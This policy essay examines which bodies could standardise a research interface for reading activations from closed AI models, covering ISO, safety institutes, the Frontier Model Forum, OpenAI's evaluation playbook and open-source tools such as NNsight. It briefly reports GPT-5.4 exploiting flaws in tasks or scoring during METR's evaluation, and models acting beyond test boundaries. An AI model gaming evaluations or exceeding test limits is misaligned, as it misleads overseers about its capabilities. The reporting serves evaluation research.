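The best-known dispute over an outside text is about Office Open XML, or OOXML, the format behind Microsoft's .docx, .xlsx and .pptx files. Microsoft gave the text, which ran to about 6,000 pages, to Ecma International, an industry standards body. Ecma approved it in December 2006 and sent it to JTC 1 on the fast track. A rival, the OpenDocument Format, had become an ISO standard earlier that year as a Publicly Available Specification. Some governments were considering buying only software that used open standards, so Microsoft had a lot of business at stake.

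The first ballot closed on 2 September 2007, and OOXML narrowly missed one threshold and clearly missed the other. In February 2008 national bodies met in Geneva for five days to deal with about 1,000 proposed responses to their comments. That was far too little time, so they settled most of the responses in a single vote, without discussing them. They then had until 29 March to change their original votes.

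| Result | Participating members in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) |

OOXML passed. If three of the 24 participating members in favour had voted no, it would have failed again, with 21 of 32 votes in favour, or 66%.

Critics said that Microsoft and its partners had packed the national committees. In Sweden, more than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the committee shortly before it voted to back OOXML. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return for joining, and called the offer a mistake that violated company policy. The Swedish standards institute then annulled the vote, officially because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden didn't take a position in the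 first ballot.

Something similar seemed to happen between countries. JTC 1 had 30 participating members before the campaign and 41 by the first ballot, and most of the newcomers voted yes. Opponents of OOXML organised too. IBM, which supported OpenDocument, lobbied against OOXML in several countries, and Microsoft complained about the lobbying.

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. An appeal could proceed only if two-thirds of the members of the ISO and IEC management boards supported it. None of the four appeals received that support, so the boards rejected them in August 2008. ISO and IEC published the standard that November as ISO/IEC 29500.

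Microsoft itself was slow to adopt the final standard. The text had a "strict" version and a "transitional" version that kept older features. Office could not save files in the strict version until Office 2013. National bodies had spent much of their effort on changes that most users never saw.

A developer that wanted to weaken a research interface would have an easier task than Microsoft had, because Microsoft needed two-thirds of the participating members to vote for its proposal, while the developer would need only a little over a third to vote against the interface. It could also succeed if enough members threatened to vote no that the committee softened the text. Its local offices and business partners could join mirror committees in 20 countries without breaking any rules, and few interpretability researchers would be there to argue with them.

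But developers would probably put less effort into influencing a standard than Microsoft did in 2007, because ISO standards are voluntary and developers could ignore a research interface they disliked. They would have more reason to try if a government planned to require the standard for selling or releasing a model.

### Bringing in the safety institutes

In a 2024 paper, Fort proposes that AI safety institutes supply some of the expertise that SC 42 lacks. Each country has only one representative in ISO, so an institute couldn't vote itself. It would advise its national standards body and could get one of its experts nominated to a working group. Fort argues that institutes could represent the public interest there and make industry capture less likely. She also suggests that allied institutes could agree on a standard first and then submit it to SC 42.

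An AISI engineer who had worked on reading activations could tell a working group on research interfaces where "layer 30" is ambiguous, a question that a national delegation of management-system specialists might not think to ask. ISO lists neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any safety institute as a liaison organisation, although institute staff could still take part through their national delegations.

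Fort also describes several obstacles. ISO and IEC respond to a "market need" that members demonstrate by approving proposals, rather than setting their own agenda. Academics and evaluators most need a research interface, but they are a small market with fairly little money. An institute would have to persuade its national body to propose the project, and find four other countries willing to supply experts. The International Network would be a good place to look for them.

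The paywall is another problem. ISO and IEC earn money by selling standards, so a doctoral student might have to pay to find out what her experiment should request. However, SC 42 supported a request in 2023 to make its terminology standard free, and the SPDX project publishes its specification on its own website. Anyone submitting a research interface should settle the right to publish the specification on their own website before handing over the text.

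The institutes would also need more staff and, in Britain's case, a clearer mandate for standards work. Some of what they know about closed models is confidential, so an AISI engineer can't tell a working group how developer A stores its activations when developer B's employee is on the call.

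## Could the Frontier Model Forum set it?

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members already share information with one another that they would not share in an SC 42 working group. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to break into them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*. The members also run the systems that a research interface would have to connect to. But the standard would constrain these same companies, and nobody else has a seat on the Forum's board.

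### Six companies and a small budget

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the American tax code, which covers trade associations. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and it does not lobby. It is separate from the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the open letter on embedded evaluators.

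To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record of safety, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Some companies outside the Forum could plausibly meet that definition, including xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The Forum's *Publications*, a list of its reports and news up to September 2026, shows no new members since Amazon and Meta. For a research interface, xAI is the most obvious gap, because DeepSeek and Moonshot already publish the weights of many of their models. Universities and evaluators can't join because they don't build frontier models.

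The board has one representative from each member. At least four of the six work in policy or public affairs, so a separate group of engineers would have to draft the standard.

The founders planned to take outside advice. In 2023, the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* promised to set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. A 2024 version of the governance page, also called *Our mission*, still promised one. The September 2026 version doesn't mention the board.

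The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and its annual report includes no staff count. The five-engineer drafting team, at $1.5 million a year, would take half of the 2025 revenue. Members could lend engineers instead, but those engineers would still answer to their employers. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by its founders and several philanthropists. More than $10 million has gone to grants, so the rest would pay the team for little more than a year.

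### Quick reports, slow agreements

The Forum has an advantage in technical competence over every public body, because its members' engineers run the serving software that outsiders mostly have to guess about.

It can also publish quickly. In the 15 weeks between 22 April and 4 August 2025, it released four technical reports on frontier AI frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will test for severe risks and respond to them. By comparison, the median SC 42 project in the sample above took 37 months.

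But those reports describe what members already do or are considering, so no company had to change anything. The information-sharing agreement is a better guide to how long a commitment takes. Sharing information was one of the Forum's original purposes and all the members stood to gain from it, but they still took 20 months after the launch to sign the agreement. A research interface would mostly benefit outsiders, so I expect it would take longer.

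In late 2026 the Forum published something closer to a specification, a draft system for rating jailbreaks. Raters give each jailbreak a score from zero to three on four scales: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. If an attacker could get the same result from existing tools, the capability gain is zero. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Anyone could comment on the draft until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

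Two companies could use this scale to describe the same flaw in the same way, but it doesn't require either company to let anyone examine its model. None of the Forum's publications from January to September 2026 has a title about outside access. They cover subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and "adversarial distillation", in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs. The work on access levels, including the call by Hurel and colleagues for a shared taxonomy, has come from outside the Forum.

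### What the August 2025 report offers an outside researcher

The last of the four reports is about third-party assessments. In it, the Frontier Model Forum describes three functions for outside assessors:

- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors can repeat its tests, review whether the tests measure the right thing, or examine the reasoning that leads from the results to a conclusion about safety.
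- Robustness means testing the model with different methods, which the assessors choose. It includes deliberate attempts to break the safeguards.
- Supplementation means adding expertise that the developer lacks. A virologist might help to design a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice about viruses.

In all three, the assessor helps answer a developer's question about whether its model is safe, whereas the researcher with 1,000 statements has her own question. Robustness comes closest to her case because she would choose her methods, and the Forum mentions that Apollo Research draws on interpretability research in this kind of work. But the Forum suggests that "a representative model version and existing documentation may be sufficient", and its report doesn't mention activations.

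Her request to developers A and B needs several things that the Forum's wording leaves open.

| What the request needs | Closest wording in the report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from a named layer | "The type and level of access vary by function" | Whether any function includes internals |
| One fixed version of each model | "a near-identical model version" | How near; different weights give different activations |
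| The same export rule at A and B | "only the minimum information necessary" | Who decides what is necessary |
| A way to apply | Developers "may engage" assessors | Whether an outsider can ask first |

The "minimum information" rule is the most important of these. It resembles the sound computer security principle of giving each user only the access that the job requires. A strict reading might even work well for her experiment, because A and B could return only her probe's accuracy.

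The rule works badly for exploratory research. Suppose the probe does well on statements about geography but fails on statements about medicine. To find out why, she may need to look at other layers, and she can't say in advance which ones. A developer could fairly reply that she hasn't shown they are necessary. Also, if each developer judges necessity for itself, A may send activations where B sends only an accuracy score. A standard could keep the rule and fix both problems by listing the minimum for each type of experiment, including exploratory work on the developer's machines.

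The Forum says its report describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and it lists access levels and secure testing environments among the subjects that need more work. That was a fair description of the field in August 2025. Less encouragingly, the Forum had published nothing specifically on those subjects by September 2026.

### Advice to NIST

Less than six weeks after that report, the Forum commented on NIST's outline for a "zero draft" of a standard on AI testing. NIST plans to hand the draft to a formal committee. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose models, based on practices like those in its own reports. It highlighted two of those reports, including the one on third-party assessments, and suggested contributing the result to SC 42.

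Some of this is expertise. The Forum compares a general-purpose model with a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. The X-ray program has a narrow range of inputs and outputs, so listing what to test is fairly easy, while a general-purpose model may have abilities that nobody thought to list. The Forum also advises distinguishing a model from the product built around it, because filters and other safeguards change how the product behaves. Anyone can follow both arguments and look for mistakes in them.

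The recommendation to use the Forum's own reports is different. Four of the letter's five endnotes cite only the Forum's publications, and the other cites METR. On outside testing, the letter could also have cited Bucknall and Trager's account of what researchers lack, which had been public since 2023. If NIST followed the advice, a rule that the Forum's members had described as their practice could become the starting text of an international standard.

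This isn't capture by itself. The Forum discloses who funds it, its letter is public, and it recommended "similar" practices as well as its own. NIST can also ask evaluators and academics for their versions of the same appendix. The Forum would have been a better "honest broker", in Tran and colleagues' sense, if it had included some of those versions itself.

### OpenAI's playbook

A single developer can also propose a standard. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) recommends how outside evaluators should test models and report the results. OpenAI wants it to inform national and international standards.

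Much of the playbook is about the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry. A model may finish a long task in one harness and fail it in another. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to say which kind of claim they are testing. Finding the most a model can do, testing how well its safeguards resist attack, and comparing two models under equal conditions each require a different set-up.

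OpenAI also asks evaluators to report anything that might have distorted the score. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. METR then excluded the runs in which the model had exploited flaws in the task or the scoring, and the estimate fell to about six hours.

This is good advice, and some of it could apply to a research interface. A paper on activations should state the exact model version, system prompt and settings for the same reason that a capability test should state its harness. But most of the duties in the playbook fall on evaluators. OpenAI's duties include giving guidance on getting the best performance from its models and, where evaluators need them, providing records of the model's written reasoning. METR and Apollo Research have had such records since GPT-5. OpenAI doesn't promise a minimum level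 of access or mention activations.

The playbook also recommends that anyone evaluating the capabilities of OpenAI's models run at least a baseline test in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This makes sense because many customers use the models that way. OpenAI suggests the open-source version of Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. A competitor could object that OpenAI has probably trained its models to work well in Codex. The Forum's other members might more readily accept a common harness that no member had built.

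OpenAI's terms of access are closer to what an outside researcher would sign. By default, the company offers evaluators the models it intends to release, with deeper access "when the evaluations necessitate it", according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the deepest access any outside tester received for GPT-5 was to a version without safety filters or training to refuse. The longest continuous access lasted between two and three weeks.

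OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One requires written approval before publication and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Another exempts results from a version that is generally available. It is unclear whether that exemption would cover activations from a released model, because the public can use the model but can't see its activations. A standard should settle this before an experiment begins.

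### What six developers could promise

The strongest argument for the Forum is that its members could switch the interface on themselves. NIST can publish a text and AISI can publish code, but neither can make a closed model return its activations. If the six companies agreed on a specification and a starting date, researchers would have somewhere to run their experiments. But the Forum's published membership criteria don't require members to follow its reports, so each company would have to commit to the specification and date separately.

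The members could also protect the interface together. Suppose a visitor to A's interface finds a way to reconstruct part of the weights from a long series of similarity tables. A could warn B privately, and both could limit the number of tables before anyone else tried it. Outside testing carries real risks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a test, in configurations that can include lowered safeguards.

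A committee of competitors might occasionally expose a weak excuse. If company A said that returning activations would double its costs, and company B had done it for only a fifth more, B's figure would be strong evidence against A's claim. But B has little reason to volunteer the figure, since a weaker standard would also save B work.

That shared interest is the main argument against the Forum, because its members would write the terms on which outsiders may examine them. The researcher with 1,000 statements could comment on a draft if the Forum published one, but neither she nor any evaluator could vote or appeal. The Forum would fail both the WTO's test of openness and the American test of balance.

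The companies could provide money without controlling how it is used if an independent body spent it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the Forum start a fund for outside assessments, run by an independent non-profit. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution the paper estimates at roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lowest contribution would be more than three times the Forum's 2025 revenue. A similar fund could pay for a reference implementation and conformance tests.

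### Competition law

American competition law also limits what the members can agree on. Each developer may generally decide for itself whom to admit, but if all six agreed never to return activations to universities, a court might treat that as an illegal boycott. The members would then have to defend the agreement, perhaps by arguing that security required it. Agreeing on how to return activations, for instance in a common file format, is much less risky than agreeing to limit who receives them, because it doesn't keep anyone out.

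The Supreme Court dealt with a rigged private standard in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep approval of plastic ones out of a widely used safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code, and its members voted 394 to 390 against approving the plastic pipes. A maker of plastic pipes sued the largest maker of steel ones, which argued that it was only trying to influence a rule that governments would later adopt. The Court held that this aim didn't protect the company from antitrust law.

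In 2004 Congress reduced the damages that standards organisations can face if they follow the principles of openness, balance and due process in Circular A-119. The Forum in its present form probably wouldn't qualify. Even if it did, the protection wouldn't cover the companies that take part.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked in September 2026 for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

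### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three of the Forum's members now plan to set standards through a different body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

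Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. Its rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration.

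Without that oversight, SAFA would differ from FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and has to approve most of its rules. The law also requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, while an AI developer could presumably stay out of SAFA. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). His opposition would also make it hard for the Forum, where Meta has a board seat, to adopt a demanding interface by consensus.

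SAFA might be somewhat more independent than the Forum. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists METR founder Beth Barnes and CAISI's Paul Christiano among the candidates for scientific adviser, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. It also mentions fears that SAFA could shut out competitors, particularly developers of open models.

Developers could also use SAFA's certificates to decide who gets access to their research interfaces. If they admitted only certified auditors, the companies that founded SAFA would have a say in choosing their own examiners. A university researcher who wants one layer's activations isn't auditing anyone, so she would need a separate way to qualify.

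## Could open-source communities set it?

University researchers don't need certification to install open-source software. Software can also become a standard without a committee. A library spreads because people find it useful, other programmers copy its interface so that existing code works with their products, and someone later writes a formal specification.

Plain-text interfaces developed in much this way. OpenAI designed its Chat Completions format for its own customers, and most open-source models now use it, according to Nvidia's documentation page *vLLM*. Nvidia has also added Anthropic's message format to its own serving software "for cross-provider compatibility". But the owner of a de facto standard can introduce a newer format, as OpenAI has since done with the Responses API, and one of Nvidia's toolkits now has to translate between that and Chat Completions.

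For model internals, the best candidate is NNsight, a Python library from Northeastern University. The same team runs the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that carries out NNsight experiments on large open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) presents the project as an answer to Bucknall and Trager's call for better research access, and calls what it defines a "technical standard".

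### One experiment, step by step

The paper's example uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the prompt "The truth is the". Forcing three particular neurons to the value 10 inverts the meaning of the output, so that the model produces "lie", for example, instead of "truth". On NDIF, the experiment runs like this:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python on her own computer. They name the model, the prompt, the layer and the three neurons, and set those neurons to 10. Another line marks the model's output with the command `.save()`.
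2. NNsight doesn't run these lines yet. It records them as an intervention graph, a map of operations in which some arrows carry values from the model into her code and others carry her values back. The graph can't contain a loop, so she can't use the result of layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run.
3. NNsight converts the graph to JSON, a common text format for data, and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes the graph to machines that already have the model loaded. If the model is spread over several machines, each one gets the whole graph.
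5. The model processes the prompt in one forward pass, from the first layer to the last. At the chosen layer, the server changes the three values and lets the remaining layers continue.
6. NDIF returns the values she marked with `.save()` and discards the rest.

The researcher with 1,000 statements could save one layer's activations for each. She could also train her probe inside the request, because NNsight supports training loops, and save only the probe's accuracy. On NDIF she can choose either, since anyone can download the models. The host of a closed model would need to add its own check before the last step, which might let her save the accuracy but not the activations.

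NNsight has since moved away from part of this design. Version 0.5, which NDIF prereleased in June 2025, lets users run any code inside an experiment. According to newer documentation, the user's code runs alongside the model and waits for each layer's values.

Free-form code is more convenient for researchers, and the makers of vLLM-Lens, the plug-in on the British government's software account, had found intervention graphs hard to debug. But free-form code is much harder for a cautious host to check. The paper's version of NNsight covered 217 basic operations, so a host could check a request against a list of them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues criticised Garçon, Anthropic's in-house research tool, because its users can run arbitrary code and therefore can't safely share one copy of a model.

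### Performance and model sizes

NNsight adds almost no delay. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with three other libraries on activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another run. With a batch of 32 examples on Llama 3.1 8B, all four took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds.

NDIF's advantage is that the model is already loaded. The team tested it on models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Sending the request and receiving the answer took about the same time for every model size, and for models with 3 billion parameters or more, NDIF was faster than running the model on a researcher's own high-performance machine. The project also ran a pilot on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

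A survey of 184 papers on model internals found that the typical model released in 2024 was about ten times as large as the typical model researchers studied that year, up from less than three times as large in 2019 and 2020. The team attributes part of the gap to engineering, because a very large model needs many chips on several machines before any experiment can start.

NDIF is now open to users for free and runs on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users of the service need an American affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can install NNsight on their own hardware. A browser version, Workbench, is available for people who don't want to write code.

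### What a closed model would need

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any developer serves a closed frontier model through NNsight, even as a pilot. According to NDIF's website, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offer only black-box access. OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire covers model internals, but it is a private arrangement, and other researchers can't send requests through it.

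Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that serving closed models is technically feasible. Anthropic's Garçon is evidence for this, since it let staff inspect large models on remote machines as early as 2021, although only Anthropic's own staff could use it. The NDIF server code is under the MIT licence, according to Ecosyste.ms, so a developer could copy it, change it and run it on its own machines without asking Northeastern.

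The developer would have to change it first, though. To write an experiment, an NNsight user downloads a "meta" version of the model, which has the structure but not the weights. This would reveal the number and width of the layers, which developers treat as secret. NDIF also lets users work with a copy of the parameters, which no closed developer would allow. A closed version would need generic layer names, such as "layer 30 of 60" or just "halfway through", and a server that blocked any operation on the weights.

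Bau (2024), NDIF's director, suggests in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* limiting how much data can leave the server to prevent model theft. Researchers can do most of their analysis inside the service, so they rarely need large downloads. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 100,000 times the size of the researcher's 20-megabyte file. Bau estimates that a thief would need the combined bandwidth of all users for months or years to copy it, and an alert host would notice.

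The limit protects less well against leaks that need little data, such as revealing a layer's width, so a host would still need export rules for particular kinds of data.

Bau also suggests that neutral organisations could host closed models, starting with the NSF-funded service. This would reassure researchers who don't want a developer to see their plans. But developers would have to hand their weights to an outside organisation, so it seems more realistic for them to start by running the open code on their own machines.

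### Several ways to ask for one layer

NNsight and its competitors have different ways of requesting an activation. One competitor, TransformerLens, is a library for examining language models on the researcher's own machines. It used to rebuild every model in its own code, which made new models slow to add. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new version that wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. The new version supports 48 architectures and gives their parts uniform names, so an experiment written for one model needs few changes for another.

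The same release shows how a default setting can change the data. Earlier versions of TransformerLens adjusted a model's weights on loading, which can change the numbers in the residual stream without changing the model's answers. Version 3.0 leaves the weights alone unless the user asks for the old behaviour. Two researchers could therefore request the same layer of the same model and get different activations because only one of them had updated. A specification would have to require activations from the unadjusted weights.

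Serving software offers even more choice. vLLM has had its own way of extracting hidden states (its term for residual-stream values) since version 0.18. Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the feature is mainly for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. Training the small model requires the large one's hidden states. The feature saves hidden states only for the prompt, so researchers who want to study the model as it writes its answer have to use something else.

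She could use vLLM-Lens or IBM's plug-in, which is controlled through a configuration file. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the plug-in's November 2026 version also works with vLLM's server and has new uses, such as spotting made-up answers. The makers of another tool, DMI, report in ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* that it records about 438 sets of values in each pass through a small model, compared with 37 for vLLM's own feature.

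Suppose the researcher wants the residual stream after the 30th layer of a 60-layer model like Llama.

| Software | What she asks for |
|---|---|
| NNsight | `model.layers[29].output` |
| TransformerLens 3.0 | `blocks.29.hook_out` |
| vLLM's own feature | Layer number 30 |
| vLLM Hook | A list of layers under `hidden_states` in a configuration file |
| vLLM-Lens | A list of layers under `output_residual_stream` |

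NNsight and TransformerLens count layers from zero, so the 30th layer is number 29. vLLM's own feature numbers the last layer's output 60 in a 60-layer model, so the 30th layer's output is number 30. A researcher who used "30" in both systems would be one layer off in one of them and might never notice.

No common format is emerging from this yet, although the programs are more alike than the table suggests. A programmer could write a translator for these requests fairly quickly. NDIF's team has also built NNterp, which standardises interpretability techniques across model architectures, according to *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract. The projects still lack a written definition that they all accept.

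The open-source projects are also competing on speed, which discourages them from settling on a shared standard. According to its release post, vLLM-Lens saved activations 10.6 times faster than the version of NNsight available then and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. In a provisional test, a newer version of NNsight matched vLLM-Lens on one chip but was 1.9 times slower on four. A standard that specified only the request and the result would let this competition continue.

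The projects also have a starting point for the conformance test. TransformerLens now comes with software that compares each wrapped model's outputs with the original's and publishes which models have passed. The test of a research interface with an open-weight model would work similarly but would also compare activations. It would need some tolerance because, as Schmitt-Ulms notes, the same model's hidden states can differ slightly between vLLM and Hugging Face's software.

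### PySyft and permission to run code

None of these libraries controls who may run which programs. PySyft, the open-source software that CAISI is trying out with OpenMined, was built to do that. It lets the data's owner approve each program, and it has also let owners tie an approval to particular inputs and limit how often the code may run.

If developers A and B installed the same version of the software with the same settings, some access conditions would be identical at both. The researcher could read the code that enforces them and test her request on a copy of the software before sending it. A could also approve a common experiment in advance, such as training a probe on one layer, so its staff wouldn't have to read many similar programs.

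PySyft and NNsight would fit together reasonably well, with NNsight used to describe the experiment and PySyft to handle its approval. But the people who write the access conditions would still have to decide whether a researcher is trustworthy and whether she may publish an embarrassing result.

### Open to everyone, run by a few

For open-weight models, open-source communities have the technical competence that NIST and SC 42 mostly lack, and they work faster than committees. NNsight went from version 0.4 in February 2025 to 0.6.3 by spring 2026. With changes this fast, code from an older paper may no longer work. In February 2025, NDIF told its users to update NNsight before running anything remotely. A standard would need to keep old versions running.

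Anyone can read the code, report a mistake or propose a change, and anyone who disagrees can copy the project and run it differently. But only a few people can accept changes to the original project. NDIF lists nine team members, all at Northeastern, and an outside advisory board of 11 people. None of the board members works for a frontier developer, which helps its independence, but they all come from American institutions. The National Science Foundation pays for the project, and the paper also acknowledges support from Open Philanthropy, a private funder. If the money ran out, the free service might end, though the code would remain.

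TransformerLens relies on even fewer people. Grants have paid for full-time work on it, according to a progress report on Manifund, a funding site. The project's main developer, Bryce Meyer, had to step back, and Jonah Larson took over in February 2026 after contributing for only a few months. Larson completed a major release two months later, so the handover seems to have gone well. Still, it would be odd for a worldwide standard to depend on one person's availability.

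Companies can gain influence over open-source projects by paying people to work on them. At least two of the three maintainers of vLLM Hook work at IBM, and outside contributors have to discuss changes to the core files with the maintainers. This is normal in open source, and without IBM the plug-in probably wouldn't exist. But a frontier developer could offer NNsight two full-time engineers. They would probably do useful work, and within a year they might know the code better than anyone and be reviewing everyone's changes. If they then argued that returning activations should be optional, a small university team would find it hard to refuse.

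### Moving to a foundation

Open-source projects often deal with these weaknesses by moving to a foundation, which can own the name, hold the money and publish rules for making decisions. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a recent example. Anthropic released it in 2024 as a common way for AI agents to use tools and data. By December 2025 there were more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the protocol, according to SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation*.

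Anthropic gave MCP away only after that. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) started that month as part of the Linux Foundation, with MCP and projects from OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation set up its governing board first, and said in a later update that formal governance models would define how each project makes changes.

The Linux Foundation told The Stack that no single member can steer the new foundation and that the projects' maintainers make technical decisions. This is an improvement on ownership by one company, but members with similar interests can still act together. DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* lists eight platinum members, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those five, or their parent companies, also belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Gold membership gives a company the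 right to nominate someone for a shared board seat, but it costs $200,000, which few interpretability groups could afford.

If NNsight moved to a foundation on these terms, developers could end up with more say over it than they have now. A better charter would reserve seats for universities and evaluators and let active contributors elect the technical committee. The foundation could also enforce the standard by allowing the project's name only for interfaces that pass the conformance test, as the Linux Foundation's cloud branch does with Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. The MIT licence lets a developer copy the code and remove the calls for activations, but it doesn't grant the right to use the trademark. Once the standard's text was mature, it could go to ISO, as SPDX did.

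MCP spread before it had a neutral owner because adopting it made each company's own products more useful. NNsight would move to a foundation with no closed model supporting it, so in this respect the comparison with MCP makes NNsight's prospects look better than they are.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

A company can also gain influence by buying the platform a project depends on. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The platform hosts more than 3 million models, and Nvidia was already one of its largest contributors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*.

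Both main research libraries rely on Hugging Face. TransformerLens wraps Hugging Face's versions of the models, and NDIF uses Hugging Face's permissions to decide who may work with a model. If Hugging Face renamed the parts of a popular model in its code, experiments in both libraries could break until somebody updated them. Hugging Face could also help the standard spread by building one format for requesting activations into its own software. Thousands of researchers would probably then start using that format without thinking about it.

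Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to all model builders and not to require anyone to use its chips. Critics quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) replied that Nvidia could still make models run fastest on its own hardware. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026). In early December, Nvidia still expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

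Nvidia has no obvious reason to oppose research on model internals, which uses a lot of chips. But frontier developers are among its biggest customers, and it might not want to promote an interface they dislike. NDIF could protect itself by keeping its own list of who may use which model and defining layer names in a document that Hugging Face doesn't control.

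## Could evaluators or the European Union set it?

Open-source programmers can define a call that returns a model's activations, but they can't make a developer support it. Third-party evaluators already negotiate with developers over access to closed models, and the European Union can demand access by law.

### The AI Evaluator Forum and AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum, which later wrote the open letter on embedded evaluators, launched publicly in San Diego in 2025. The invitation, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes it as a network of independent evaluation organisations "working in the public interest". The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, lists 26 authors, including people from METR, Transluce, Epoch AI and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing.

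AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They add that AEF-1 doesn't specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

AEF-1's wording suits the researcher with 1,000 statements better than the Frontier Model Forum's "minimum information" rule does. Her experiment studies the model's internals, so sufficient access has to include activations or at least a probe that runs on the developer's machines. But developers A and B could still disagree about which of the two is sufficient, and the clause doesn't help her specify a layer or a file format. The clause belongs in the access conditions and could be a good opening sentence for them.

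SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, follows AEF-1 and has published its own rules on openness. Developers may not redact its results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio withholds dangerous information and protected intellectual property, and it states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. The exception for intellectual property could cover many findings about a model's internals, because developers treat even the width of a layer as secret. Before anyone runs an experiment, a standard should list which measurements count as intellectual property.

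### AVERI's four assurance levels

AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy work at OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, much as accountants verify company accounts. It grades audits by how much confidence their results deserve.

| Level | What the auditor relies on or can establish | Status in January 2026 |
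|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers one system | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
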